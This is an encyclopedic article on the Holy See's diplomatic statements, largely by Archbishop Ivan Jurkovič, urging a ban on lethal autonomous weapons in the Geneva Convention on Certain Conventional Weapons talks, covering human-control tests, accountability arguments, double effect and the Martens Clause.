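# Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič and the Holy See's statements on autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2017–2021

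## The expert group, the Holy See's seat in it, and its position before 2017

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapon, but have not agreed on a definition. Since 2017 the talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), which any party to the treaty may attend. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is one of those parties. Between 2017 and 2021 it repeatedly urged the group to prohibit such weapons, and for most of that time Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič headed its mission in Geneva. The Holy See had already set out its main arguments and a test for human control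 by the end of 2016.

### The treaty and its consensus rule

All of the CCW's bans and restrictions on weapons are in protocols attached to it, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. A UN conference wrote the treaty and adopted it in October 1980 with three protocols, on weapons that wound with fragments X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, and on incendiary weapons. The parties added a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995 and rules on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

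Article 8, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), sets out the procedure for making another protocol. Any party may propose a protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover, and the UN passes the proposal to all the others. If a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen of them, agree, the UN convenes a conference open to all states. The conference may adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, a rule the parties recalled in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

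The consensus rule rests on that phrase about "the same manner", which supports it less firmly than delegates tend to assume. The 1980 conference adopted the treaty without a vote. Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021) attributes this to the delegates' failure to agree on how to vote, and says later meetings treated the non-decision as a precedent. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" appears in neither Article 8 nor the rules of procedure. According to Rosert, UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another method, and she proposes a two-thirds majority. Caughley, however, thought a new protocol clearly needs consensus, and saw room for votes only on lesser questions, such as which of two rival drafts to work from.

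In November 2017 the parties explicitly instructed the expert group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", as quoted in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

Consensus here means that no party objects, so each of the treaty's 123 parties in December 2016 held something close to a veto. A party does not have to oppose a whole proposal, since it can withhold agreement until the others delete a sentence. In November 2026 Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a mandate on autonomous weapons, and the other parties removed it (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

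Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions could not overcome vetoes in the CCW, so they concluded separate treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008. The drawback is that the objectors stay out of such treaties. Caughley observed during the cluster-munitions dispute that many CCW members valued a weaker text because it might draw in major producers and users who would never join the stricter treaty. The Holy See faced the same trade-off over autonomous weapons, because it was asking for a strict rule in a forum that included the United States, Russia and China.

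### From informal meetings to an expert group

In 2013, the parties agreed on a first mandate to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), as de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi recount in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*. Three informal meetings of experts followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The meetings were not binding, and the chairpersons submitted reports under their own responsibility, so delegations did not have to accept what the reports said. De La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume, which a Catholic foundation near Geneva published in 2017, also reprints the Holy See's main texts from 2014 to 2016.

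The Fifth Review Conference met in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016. In its first decision, it created the expert group, gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and appointed Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair. The group was "open-ended", meaning that every party could take part, and it had to report to the parties' annual meeting.

The expert group discusses issues and makes recommendations. The High Contracting Parties, which are the Holy See and the states that have joined the treaty, make decisions at their annual Meeting and at review conferences held about every five years. Press reports often confuse these bodies. In 2017 the group's task was to explore options, and it had no authority to negotiate a protocol.

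### Observer at the UN, party to the treaty

The Holy See is an observer at the United Nations rather than a member, so its ambassador in Geneva has the title Permanent Observer. Under the CCW, however, it has the same standing as any state. The UN treaty register's entry for the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* dates the Holy See's accession to 22 July 1997. The Holy See (2005) gave the date as 16 June 1997 in the declaration it made on joining the protocol on explosive remnants of war. The document was probably signed on the earlier date and deposited on the later one.

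When the Holy See joined the treaty in 1997, it attached a declaration that called the recent changes to the mines protocol "insufficient and inadequate" and said it was joining to support a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. So from the start it treated membership as a way to press other parties to go further than the treaty did.

The United Nations report on the expert group's 2018 session lists the Holy See among the High Contracting Parties to the treaty. Ghana and Iran, which had not joined, are listed separately as observers, and campaign groups and universities have their own lists. As a party, the Holy See can submit working papers, propose a protocol and count towards the eighteen states needed to convene a conference. It can also withhold consensus, which formally makes it the equal of Russia or the United States. But this power is much less useful to the Holy See, because a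 veto protects existing law and the Holy See wanted new law.

### Jurkovič's appointment

Jurkovič, a Slovenian canon lawyer born in 1952, entered the Holy See's diplomatic service in 1984. He was nuncio, or papal ambassador, to Belarus from 2001, to Ukraine from 2004 and to Russia from 2011, with Uzbekistan added later that year. Pope Francis named him Permanent Observer in Geneva on 13 February 2016, to succeed Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, and moved him to Canada on 5 June 2021. He took over in Geneva two months before the third informal meeting on LAWS, and Tomasi and the mission's staff had already worked out most of the position he presented there.

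### What Tomasi had argued

Tomasi raised the subject at the parties' annual meeting in November 2013, in a speech mostly about drones. He said the most critical problem was that pre-programmed systems cannot make moral judgments over life and death (Tomasi, 2013, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones, November 14, 2013*). He supported the proposed mandate to begin talks. He also warned that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee sound ethical decisions, because a drone operator may lack the training, information or time to make them. This was an early version of a concern that later ran through the whole debate, that a person can be present without exercising real control.

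He gave the first informal meeting a fuller statement on 13 May 2014, which Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) published in full. International humanitarian law, the law on how war may be fought, requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Tomasi doubted that programmers could reduce either task to a technical matter. But he added that even a machine able to comply with both rules would not be acceptable, because decisions to kill call for compassion and insight, and a person must be meaningfully involved in them. He made several further objections:

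- Nobody could be held sufficiently accountable for a violation that such a weapon committed.
- A government that risks no casualties of its own would find it politically easier to go to war.
- Once large states had developed these weapons, others would copy them without much difficulty.

He named the protocol on blinding lasers as the model for acting early. The choice was reasonable, since the parties recorded that there had still been no confirmed use of such lasers by December 2016.

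The claim that compliance is not enough sets the Holy See apart from many other critics. In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the legal scholar Mauri points out that an objection based on unreliable technology no longer applies once the technology becomes reliable, whereas the Holy See's objection still would. He also finds a weakness in the Holy See's objection. The law does not require a human soldier to spare a legitimate target out of pity, so the loss of pity is a moral complaint and, taken alone, gives no legal ground for a ban. Mauri looks for one in the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies.

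### The 2015 paper on ethical questions

The mission set out its philosophy at length in a paper of 16 April 2015, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprint. Its central idea is prudence in the sense of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, the virtue, learned through experience, of applying general principles to particular cases. A judge does more than deduce a verdict from a statute, and sometimes a person has to break the letter of a rule to preserve its spirit. The mission asked how anyone could program a system to transgress its own rules. This objection is strongest against software whose rules an engineer has written out. For machines that learn from experience, the mission objected instead that nobody could say which past situations such a machine should treat as a guide.

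In the paper, the mission also answered the standard argument for these weapons, that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage or revenge and machines would not. It said that an officer with serious training in both the law and human values can do a great deal to reduce the barbarity of war. This may be true, but it compares the machine with a very good soldier. The argument is about ordinary troops, and the mission offered no evidence about them.

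It gave three reasons for a ban: commanders could escape responsibility by blaming a malfunction; war would become even more inhuman without people present who might show mercy or seek reconciliation; and political leaders, unable to keep up with their machines, would stop making real decisions. The proposed ban would cover any weapon that combines the capacity to kill with a possible loss of effective human control, which the mission expressly said could include automatic weapons short of full autonomy.

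### The 2016 test for human control

The working paper of 7 April 2016, *Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is the most precise of these texts. In it the mission defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and trigger action on a target without human supervision. It then listed three things to specify about any such machine, and the condition each must meet for human control to count as "significant".

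| Element | What one has to specify | Condition for "significant" control |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Its degree and duration, since human supervision may be absent permanently or only for a time | A human can switch off the autonomous mode at any time |
| Behaviour | Everything the machine might do, whether it runs a fixed algorithm or can learn and reprogram itself | All the possible behaviours are well known |
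| Environment | Its geographical boundaries, the people and goods inside them, and all likely events | The environment is perfectly circumscribed and known |

A machine has to meet all three conditions. The second allows some uncertainty. The mission saw no particular problem with an unarmed robot whose next move nobody can predict, as long as its whole range of moves is known and lawful and it works in a known place. A weapon that can reprogram itself cannot meet all three, because by the mission's definition nobody can know its full range of moves.

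Read strictly, this test is very hard to pass. A fixed-program weapon could pass it while guarding a fenced area that everyone has left. It is difficult to think of a city where the environment would be "perfectly" known, and the mission had written a year earlier that future wars would take place mainly in cities. The test may therefore exclude nearly all offensive uses. It is unclear whether the drafters intended that, since they wrote only that an armed machine that lacks supervision or operates in an open environment was likely to pose "serious problems" of law or ethics.

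Mauri reads the Holy See's position as also treating a nominally supervised weapon as autonomous if it acts too fast for a human to respond. In their editorial for the 2017 volume, the mission's staff later proposed considering a ban on "innovative" armed robots, meaning machines with no human supervision of their programming, piloting or learning. This is a much smaller class of weapons than the 2015 paper would have banned.

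### Jurkovič's two statements of 2016

Jurkovič presented the working paper to the third informal meeting on 11 April 2016. He stressed prevention, arguing that states had usually regulated weapons, such as nuclear and chemical weapons, cluster munitions and landmines, only after grave human tragedies. He also argued that sophisticated weapons do not protect anyone from terrorists who use crude methods and are ready to die. Mauri objects that such arguments concern the decision to go to war and do not address whether a machine may kill a particular person. The objection seems right, though such arguments may persuade defence ministries more than appeals to compassion do. Jurkovič ended by asking the CCW to prohibit the weapons.

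His speech to the Fifth Review Conference on 12 December 2016 dealt first with incendiary weapons and with explosives in populated areas (Vatican Radio, 2016). He then urged the parties to create the expert group on LAWS, which he called "the least that the CCW can do", and to enter into "honest negotiations". He repeated that prevention and prohibition were the best option. Four days later the conference created the group but did not give it a mandate to negotiate.

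### Rival words for control

Between 2014 and 2016, the Holy See used several terms for the human role it wanted to preserve. Tomasi spoke of "meaningful" human intervention in 2014. The 2015 paper used "effective control" and "absolute human supervision", and the 2016 test used "significant" control. In December 2016, Jurkovič returned to the word "meaningful" with the phrase "meaningful human involvement".

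States had not settled on the wording either. Human Rights Watch (2018), which campaigns for a ban, told the expert group in April 2018 that virtually all states now agreed on keeping human control over the use of force. Most used the term "human control", though a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment". Some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to make clear that the control had to be real. Human Rights Watch thought "meaningful" was the strongest of these.

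The three adjectives imply different standards. "Appropriate" leaves most of the judgment to the military that uses the weapon, which can decide that very little control is appropriate in a given case. "Effective" suggests asking whether an operator's intervention would work. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere, without specifying it, and the 2016 test was an attempt to specify it. In the conclusions that the expert group adopted in August 2018, the parties chose none of the three and agreed to keep discussing the "extent and quality of the human-machine interaction", a phrase to which nobody had objected.

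## November 2017 and April 2018: why a machine cannot answer for killing

Jurkovič spoke on 13 November 2017, the first day of the expert group's first session. Mauri quotes a passage from the statement but reports that the website of the UN office in Geneva did not carry the text. Jurkovič acknowledged that weapons able to learn for themselves would be unpredictable, but he was more concerned that people would lose sight of who was responsible for a killing. He developed this point into a longer argument at the second session, in April 2018.

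### The human agent and the "electronic person"

Jurkovič told the first session that the "disappearance or concealment of the human agent" was a problem for the foundation of law as well as for ethics. A court must be able to attribute an act to somebody. If a weapon picks its own target, the officer who launched it can deny choosing that target. The weapon cannot be held responsible for the choice either, because a machine is "only a complex set of circuits".

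He then warned against giving any robot, civilian or military, an "electronic personality". The phrase came from a recent dispute in the European Union. In February 2017 the European Parliament had recommended studying a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The secretariat of COMECE, the commission of Catholic bishops' conferences in the EU, replied that responsibility requires a capacity for freedom, which is more than autonomy. The Belgian philosopher Dominique Lambert quotes both texts in the volume that de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi edited. He adds that the new status would be a legal fiction that the people who really made a decision could hide behind.

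The objection to the word "person" is not very strong, since the law already treats companies as persons and nobody concludes that a company has a conscience. A more serious, practical worry is that if victims could claim against the robot, its maker or owner might escape liability. Shifting responsibility to the robot would be absurd in a war crimes case, because no court can punish a weapon.

Jurkovič ended the passage by saying that to a machine a human being is "only a datum, a set of numbers among others". Lambert explicitly rejects the claim this seems to make, that death by machine is a special indignity. He writes that a napalm attack from a low-flying aircraft respects human dignity just as little, and that his own objection concerns what becomes of the attacker's act. Gunners and drone operators also work from coordinates and images, but they can stop and wonder who the figure on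 the screen is, and the Holy See wanted to preserve that possibility.

### Moral judgment and algorithms

Jurkovič addressed the second session on its opening day, 9 April 2018, and Crux, a Catholic news site, quoted him at length. He said that anyone who intervenes with arms must weigh the decision carefully and keep checking that the intervention is legitimate and lawful, tasks he thought "too nuanced to be entrusted to a machine". He argued that moral judgment draws on much more than a "collection of algorithms", a phrase Tomasi had used in 2014, and that no programmer could reproduce a person's ability to understand a situation and apply the appropriate rule.

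Lambert had given fuller reasons in 2017. He thought utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise well-being, was the only ethical theory engineers could build into a weapon, because it works by calculation. Even then, somebody has to decide how to put a number on a life, how far into the future to follow the consequences, and how much risk to accept, which a program cannot decide even if it can calculate the risk.

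Engineers could instead let the machine learn its principles from examples. They must then choose the examples and the teacher, and the machine may treat whatever is common around it as normal, including conduct that the law forbids. Lambert pointed to self-learning programs that had quickly picked up racist and warlike talk after repeated exposure to it.

These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could have a neutral morality of its own. They don't show that it would judge worse than a soldier, who also learns from examples and teachers that somebody else chose. The contrast between judgment and rules is also dated. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher from Hong Kong, told the same session that civilian AI was moving from rules-based systems to machine learning, according to the *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018) from the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS. Current language models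 can discuss what a rule is for and suggest when to depart from it.

The Holy See has kept to this view. Fox News reported that in August 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, by then its Permanent Observer in Geneva, said that no set of algorithms, "no matter how complex", could replicate moral judgment. This is a claim about what a machine is, so good test results would not refute it.

### Responsibility and the incentive to fight

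Jurkovič said in April that increased automation would blur or erase accountability. He wanted "traceability of the use of force", meaning that investigators can trace an attack to the people responsible for it. Without it, he foresaw "a total lack of accountability" for violations of humanitarian and human rights law.

Lambert's version is more cautious. He accepts that in principle a person who commits a crime through an intermediary, human or mechanical, remains responsible for it, but he worries about what happens in practice. The authorities can blame a malfunction, as the mission had warned in 2015, or drag out any trial with requests for one expert report after another until the real culprits escape conviction. If the weapon belongs to a network of other machines, finding the individual whose decision led to the deaths is even harder. Lambert also thinks some governments might choose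 such weapons for this reason.

This is plausible, but it describes a dilution of responsibility, and Jurkovič's "total lack" is a much stronger claim. Detailed records and a named responsible officer for every mission could prevent the dilution, but a state that wanted to hide its responsibility would provide neither.

Jurkovič added that the loss of accountability "could progressively incite to war". He presumably meant that leaders who do not expect to answer for violations have one less reason to hold back. Lambert expected the violence to spread, because a country attacked by machines has no enemy soldiers within reach and its fighters are likely to turn to terrorism or guerrilla war. Even two robot armies would not fight only each other, he argued, because each side looks for the other's weak point, which is always human life.

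Testing this argument would require comparing how readily governments used force before and after they acquired remote weapons, which neither man did. Other delegations shared the concern, though. The summary from the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS includes a lower threshold for the use of force among the security problems that delegations mentioned in April.

### Double effect

As an example of what defeats a machine, Jurkovič named moral dilemmas and the principle of double effect. Catholic moralists apply this principle to acts that have both a good and a bad result, and usually trace it to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual form, a person may perform such an act only if it meets four conditions:

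- The act is good in itself, or at least not wrong.
- The person intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

For example, a commander might want to destroy an arms depot beside a row of houses, expecting the explosion to kill about five residents. Attacking a depot is an ordinary act of war, so in a legitimate war the first condition holds. The third also holds, because the deaths contribute nothing to the plan, which would work just as well if the houses were empty. The third condition would fail if the commander bombed the houses to frighten the enemy into surrender. Software could perhaps check both conditions, given a map and a clear statement of the mission.

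The fourth condition is harder. A program can estimate how many people will die and how many shells the depot holds, but those figures don't show how many shells are worth a life. Anyone who enters an exchange rate in advance makes that moral judgment without having seen this depot or the bus that has just stopped outside it. The condition about intention raises a different problem. A commander can regret the expected deaths, wait for an hour when the residents are out, and call off the attack if they come home early. A machine can follow instructions to wait or call off the attack, but if Jurkovič is right about what machines are, it has no intentions, good or bad.

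He did not say which condition he had in mind, only that a machine would be "ineffective" when faced with such questions. His complaint about nuance best fits the condition that harm be weighed against benefit, which has a close counterpart in the legal rule of proportionality. A weapon that could not weigh the two would therefore fail a legal test as well as a moral one.

Lambert made a weaker claim. He wrote that in dilemmas a machine "generally does no better than a human person", because neither has an automatic rule to follow. This allows that a machine might do no worse, but he insisted that a person has to make the choice.

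### Where the wording came from

Much of what Jurkovič said at the two sessions came from that 2017 volume, which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation published. Two members of his own staff, Father Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, wrote its editorial, and Lambert wrote its three essays. Some of the April wording is nearly identical:

| Subject | 2017 volume | Jurkovič, 9 April 2018 |
|---|---|---|
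| Duty to keep checking an armed intervention | "at all times verify its legitimacy, legality and conformity" | The same words |
| A world run by machines | "autonomous machines are left to manage, rigidly or randomly" | "autonomous systems are left to manage, rigidly or randomly" |
| Why people want such weapons | "a lure that conceals desperation" | "a lure for dominance that conceals desperation" |

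The simplest explanation is that the mission's staff drafted the speech and reused their own text. The editorial condenses Lambert's main essay, which Abi Ghanem translated into English. The November passage about circuits and electronic personality also follows that essay almost word for word. So Lambert seems to be the main source for this stage of the Holy See's argument, though the mission may also have influenced him. The mission had already argued in 2015 that judging well sometimes means breaking the letter of a rule, and Lambert published an article on robots and peace the same year. The reference to double effect was probably the mission's own addition.

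One of the changes weakened the argument. In the editorial, the "lure" was the idea that machines could wage a "moral" and "human" war. Abi Ghanem and Saldi were answering engineers such as Ronald Arkin, who expect robots to commit fewer atrocities than soldiers. Jurkovič left out "moral" and "human" and added "dominance", so he accused the weapons' supporters of a bad motive instead of answering their best argument.

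Lambert put his own case to the expert group on 12 April, as one of five independent experts on a panel. He said that nobody can hold a machine accountable or punish it. Software with an ethical component might help a judge by supplying legal information, he argued, but it could not replace the judge in making the ruling. He asked delegates to distinguish help with a decision from the decision itself. The chair, Ambassador Gill, responded that people who work alongside machines tend to hand over more and more responsibility to them, and suggested that the group return to this. This is a problem for Lambert's distinction, because an officer who always accepts the machine's advice is no longer making the decision.

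### The case against a ban

In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018) counted 26 supporters of a ban after the April session, including the Holy See. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which lobbied for a ban. China was among the 26, but it supported a ban only on use, not on development or production. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any move to negotiate new law, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need for it yet.

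The United States had submitted a working paper on autonomy in weapon systems three days before the November session. For April it submitted another, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists under a title that begins "Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies". *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), a later US statement to the expert group, holds that humanitarian law does not require "human control" as such, but does require people to use weapons in accordance with distinction, proportionality and precaution. It adds that they can take precautions by, for instance, issuing warnings, monitoring the weapon or fitting it with a mechanism that destroys it if it misses. The American delegation also argued that autonomous functions can carry out a commander's intention more accurately and reliably.

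In April 2018, delegations that considered existing law sufficient said that states remain responsible for any lethal force they use in war, and that individuals can be held legally responsible at every stage of a weapon's development and deployment. On this view, it does not matter that a machine cannot answer for killing, because the law applies to the people who build and deploy it.

Some legal scholars go further and expect autonomous weapons to make war more humane. Mauri counts Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who published "Out of the Loop" in 2013, among them. In his summary, these scholars argue that machines may come to perceive a situation better than soldiers do, that designers can program them to comply with the law, and that some human presence will always remain for the critical functions. He adds that many of them accept autonomous weapons only if humans keep meaningful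 control. That puts them closer to the Holy See than the dispute over a ban suggests, although they may mean something much looser by control than the mission did in its 2016 test.

Two of Lambert's fellow panellists argued that machines could perform better than people. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor at Duke University, said that because people take time to perceive a situation and act on it, autonomous weapons would discriminate far better between targets, provided engineers solved the existing problems with computer perception. She also worried about how anyone would certify the weapons. Viacheslav Pshikhopov, who directs a robotics institute in Russia, said that human error caused 10 per cent of all losses of unmanned systems, and cited an American example in which software identified moving objects with fewer mistakes than people made.

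Lambert saw the same human slowness as a safeguard. In the 2017 volume he compared human limitations to a fuse, which cuts the current before a destructive process runs out of control. Both views may be right, in different settings. Speed matters when a rocket is seconds away, but a few minutes' delay does much less harm when the target is a building. In April, delegates discussed an existing defensive system against rockets, artillery and mortars that relies on automation to react in time while an operator watches. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a list of speakers, records a technical presentation by the United States on 11 April, which was probably about this system.

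Delegates also discussed an underwater vessel, still in development, that would compare sonar readings with a register of ships and withhold or divert its torpedoes if it recognised a civilian ship. This is a good example of a machine that might spare civilians, but it is an easy case because the register defines in advance which ships count as civilian, and there are no houses near a target on the open sea.

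### What better machines would leave open

Better sensors and records, and a law that made a named commander liable, would meet several of Jurkovič's objections. They would not meet the one Tomasi had already made in 2014, that it is wrong to delegate the decision to kill however well the machine would make it. The Holy See would still object in Mauri's test case, where an autonomous weapon attacks an enemy combatant in full compliance with the law and there is no doubt about who is responsible. In April 2018 Jurkovič hinted at a legal basis for this objection when he referred to the dictates of "public conscience".

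Lambert's defence of the claim starts from the idea that people reveal themselves through their conscious choices. He argues that when a weapon that can learn or reprogram itself attacks somebody, the attack looks like a human action but is no longer linked to a human decision. The obvious reply is that a commander did decide to launch the weapon. Artillery crews do not know exactly whom they will hit, yet most people still regard the shelling as the crews' own action.

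A lot depends on how specific the commander's decision has to be. An order to destroy any tank in a particular valley this afternoon is close to a decision about a target, but an order to attack any threat in a city over the next month leaves almost everything to the machine. Lambert's argument is much more convincing in the second case. The United States recognised the same difficulty in 2020, when it proposed that the expert group examine weapons that select targets their operator had not specifically intended to strike. It also asked when a commander may lawfully rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective.

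Pshikhopov asked the panel whether it is better under humanitarian law to let a human operator make the wrong decision and people die, or to use smart weapons that cause far fewer casualties. If the weapons performed as he expected, a government that followed the Holy See's advice would accept deaths it could have prevented. Lambert's comparison with the courts suggests a possible answer, since many people would want a human judge to pass sentence even if software made fewer mistakes. But the family living next to the arms depot, unlike a defendant, cannot appeal to a higher court, and would probably prefer whichever attacker was less likely to kill them.

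## August 2018 to 2020: the Martens Clause and the call for a prohibition

In April 2018 Jurkovič told the expert group that an autonomous weapon might treat conduct as acceptable when no specific rule outlaws it but it is "still forbidden by dictates of morality and public conscience". Mauri reads this as an allusion to the Martens Clause, which appears in many treaties on the law of war, and finds no earlier trace of the clause in the Holy See's statements. By August the mission was citing it by name. The clause could turn a moral objection into a legal one only if it has legal force of its own, and lawyers have long disputed whether it does.

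### A compromise from 1899

The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. Delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The military powers wanted to be free to execute them, while smaller states, which expected to be occupied, wanted them to have combatant status. Martens proposed a deliberately vague text as a stopgap that both sides could accept. The Lieber Institute's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* quotes the original, in which the laws of humanity and the requirements of public conscience protect people "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued".

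Later treaties repeated the Martens Clause, and the CCW's preamble contains a version of it. Under this version, custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases not covered by the convention, its protocols or any other agreement. The mention of combatants matters because the Holy See objects to a machine's decision to kill, whether the target is a civilian or an enemy soldier.

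### Whether the clause binds by itself

Established custom binds states even without the Martens Clause, so the dispute is about the clause's references to humanity and public conscience. Many lawyers think these cannot make a weapon illegal on their own. In Mauri's survey of the case law, judges have used the clause to confirm a result already reached under existing law, to support a new interpretation, or to reject the argument that whatever the treaties do not forbid is allowed. Many governments also denied that the clause was binding when the International Court of Justice considered the legality of nuclear weapons in the 1990s.

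In its 1996 opinion the court accepted the clause as customary law but did not hold that it outlawed nuclear weapons. Judge Shahabuddeen dissented. He found it hard to see what rule the clause laid down if it only reminded states of rules that existed elsewhere, as Ticehurst recounts in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997). He also thought that the effect of its principles changes over time, so they might come to forbid a way of fighting that they permitted a century earlier. Other supporters of a binding clause appeal to natural law, the idea that some legal norms hold whether or not states have consented to them. Catholic thought has a long natural-law tradition, so this reading is easy for the Holy See to accept.

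The Italian lawyer Antonio Cassese proposed a middle position. A customary rule normally requires consistent practice by states and their belief that the practice is obligatory. Cassese argued that the clause relaxes the first requirement in the law of war and gives more weight to the second. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view in 2000. This reading makes the clause easier to apply to new weapons, since states can have little practice with weapons that hardly exist. But it also makes the convictions of states decisive, and states were divided on autonomous weapons.

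### August 2018: the clause as a compass

On 27 August 2018 the expert group discussed how to characterise the weapons, and Reaching Critical Will lists an unnamed delegate of the Holy See among the speakers. The delegate probably delivered the statement that Mauri quotes. In it, the Holy See proposed the ethical implications of the weapons as the "starting point for a common understanding" of them, and called the Martens Clause "a crucial regulating compass for our work".

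The chair's summary, annexed to the session's report, lists the attributes that delegations had suggested for defining autonomous weapons. One was a system that operates with no human control after activation and outside the chain of command, which few armies would want. Another was any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which arguably includes guns already in service that shoot down incoming missiles. The Holy See wanted delegates to ask first what is wrong with delegating killing to a machine, and then to define the weapons accordingly.

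The group did not accept this order of work. Its report records that a definition "should neither predetermine nor prejudge policy choices". That caution is reasonable, because anyone who defines a weapon by what makes it wrong has already decided to ban it. The parties also noted that purely technical criteria might not be enough, since the technology changes quickly.

Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg tried something close to the Holy See's approach in March 2019. Kayser and Beck (2019), in *Convergence?*, a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, reprint their list of four features. The three governments thought each of these, on its own, would raise serious legal, humanitarian or ethical concerns in a lethal weapon:

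- It can run through a whole targeting cycle, up to the use of lethal force, without human intervention.
- It can switch itself to lethal mode.
- Nobody can interrupt or deactivate its autonomous mode.
- It can redefine its own mission.

The last two closely resemble what the Holy See's 2016 test for human control ruled out, but there is no evidence that the three governments took them from that test.

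Others also invoked the clause. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Fail Key Moral, Legal Test* (2018), published six days before the August session, argued that the weapons would violate it. In a paper dated 3 April 2018, the International Committee of the Red Cross had listed 33 parties to the debate that had referred to the clause or its content. The list includes the Holy See, although Mauri finds the Holy See's first allusion to the clause in a speech given six days later, so the Red Cross presumably counted looser appeals to humanity. France and Germany are also on the list, though neither was asking for a ban, so invoking the clause evidently did not commit a government to seeking one.

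### November 2018: "prohibiting LAWS"

The treaty's parties, who had the power to make decisions, held their annual meeting from 21 to 23 November 2018. Jurkovič spoke at this meeting, though Crux reported that he spoke to "a group of experts". Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2018) lists the Holy See in the general debate on 21 November and again on 22 November, when the parties considered the expert group's report. The press gives only 22 November. Much of the speech was about incendiary weapons and explosives in populated areas, which would have suited the general debate better, so the mission may have combined two statements in one text.

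On autonomous weapons, Jurkovič called precaution and prevention "the only options that will ensure a sound and lasting outcome", according to Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018). He said that the parties had a duty to act promptly to prevent an arms race and rising inequality and instability. He asked the convention to take "a courageous and enlightened decision of prohibiting LAWS", as it had done with other weapons. Crux gives the land-mine ban and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as examples, but these look like the reporter's additions, and states concluded both outside the CCW. The blinding-laser protocol, which Tomasi had cited in 2014, is a much better precedent.

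Jurkovič used the plain word "prohibiting". The passages the two outlets quote include neither "legally binding instrument", the usual diplomatic term for a treaty or protocol, nor "meaningful human control". The absence of the first term matters little, because a new prohibition under the CCW would have to be a protocol. On the human role, he said the various proposals before the parties shared "the need to retain the human person at the heart of decisions" about injurious or lethal force.

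In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument that would ensure human control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning the selection and attack of targets. France and Germany wanted a political declaration. Both camps could say that they kept the human person at the heart of the decision, because the phrase was too loose to help choose between the proposals. The Holy See's own 2016 test would have been more useful for that.

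The arms race argument had a different problem, because the United States and Russia had already said they would reject a negotiating mandate, as Acheson (2018) reported in *New law needed now* during the August session. A ban without them might still discourage other states from buying the weapons, but it would not stop a race between the two.

Jurkovič was pleased that delegations were converging on the ethical and legal questions, according to a Vatican News report by Gomes, *Holy See urges reduction of cruelty, human suffering in conflicts*. There was little agreement on what to do. In August, delegates had negotiated their report until after one in the morning. The only recommendation they could agree on, according to Acheson's *Mind the downward spiral* (2018), was to continue with the same mandate. They had recommended ten days of meetings for 2019, but the group met for seven.

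### March 2019: can a machine answer to public conscience?

On 26 March 2019, in a debate on the challenges autonomous weapons pose to humanitarian law, Jurkovič asked how the weapons could "respond to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". He added that removing human agency would undermine the foundation of law as well as ethics, as he had argued in 2017. CatholicPhilly (2019) reported on the speech. Mauri quotes a further passage, on decisions that require people to interpret a rule "in order to save the spirit" of it. This idea came from the mission's 2015 paper.

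Estonia's delegation in effect answered Jurkovič's question at the same session, saying that weapon systems themselves have no obligation to comply with the law and that the critical question is whether an operator can use them lawfully. Defenders of existing law had made the same argument in April 2018. On this view, Jurkovič's question was misdirected, since no one expects existing weapons such as missiles to respond to public conscience.

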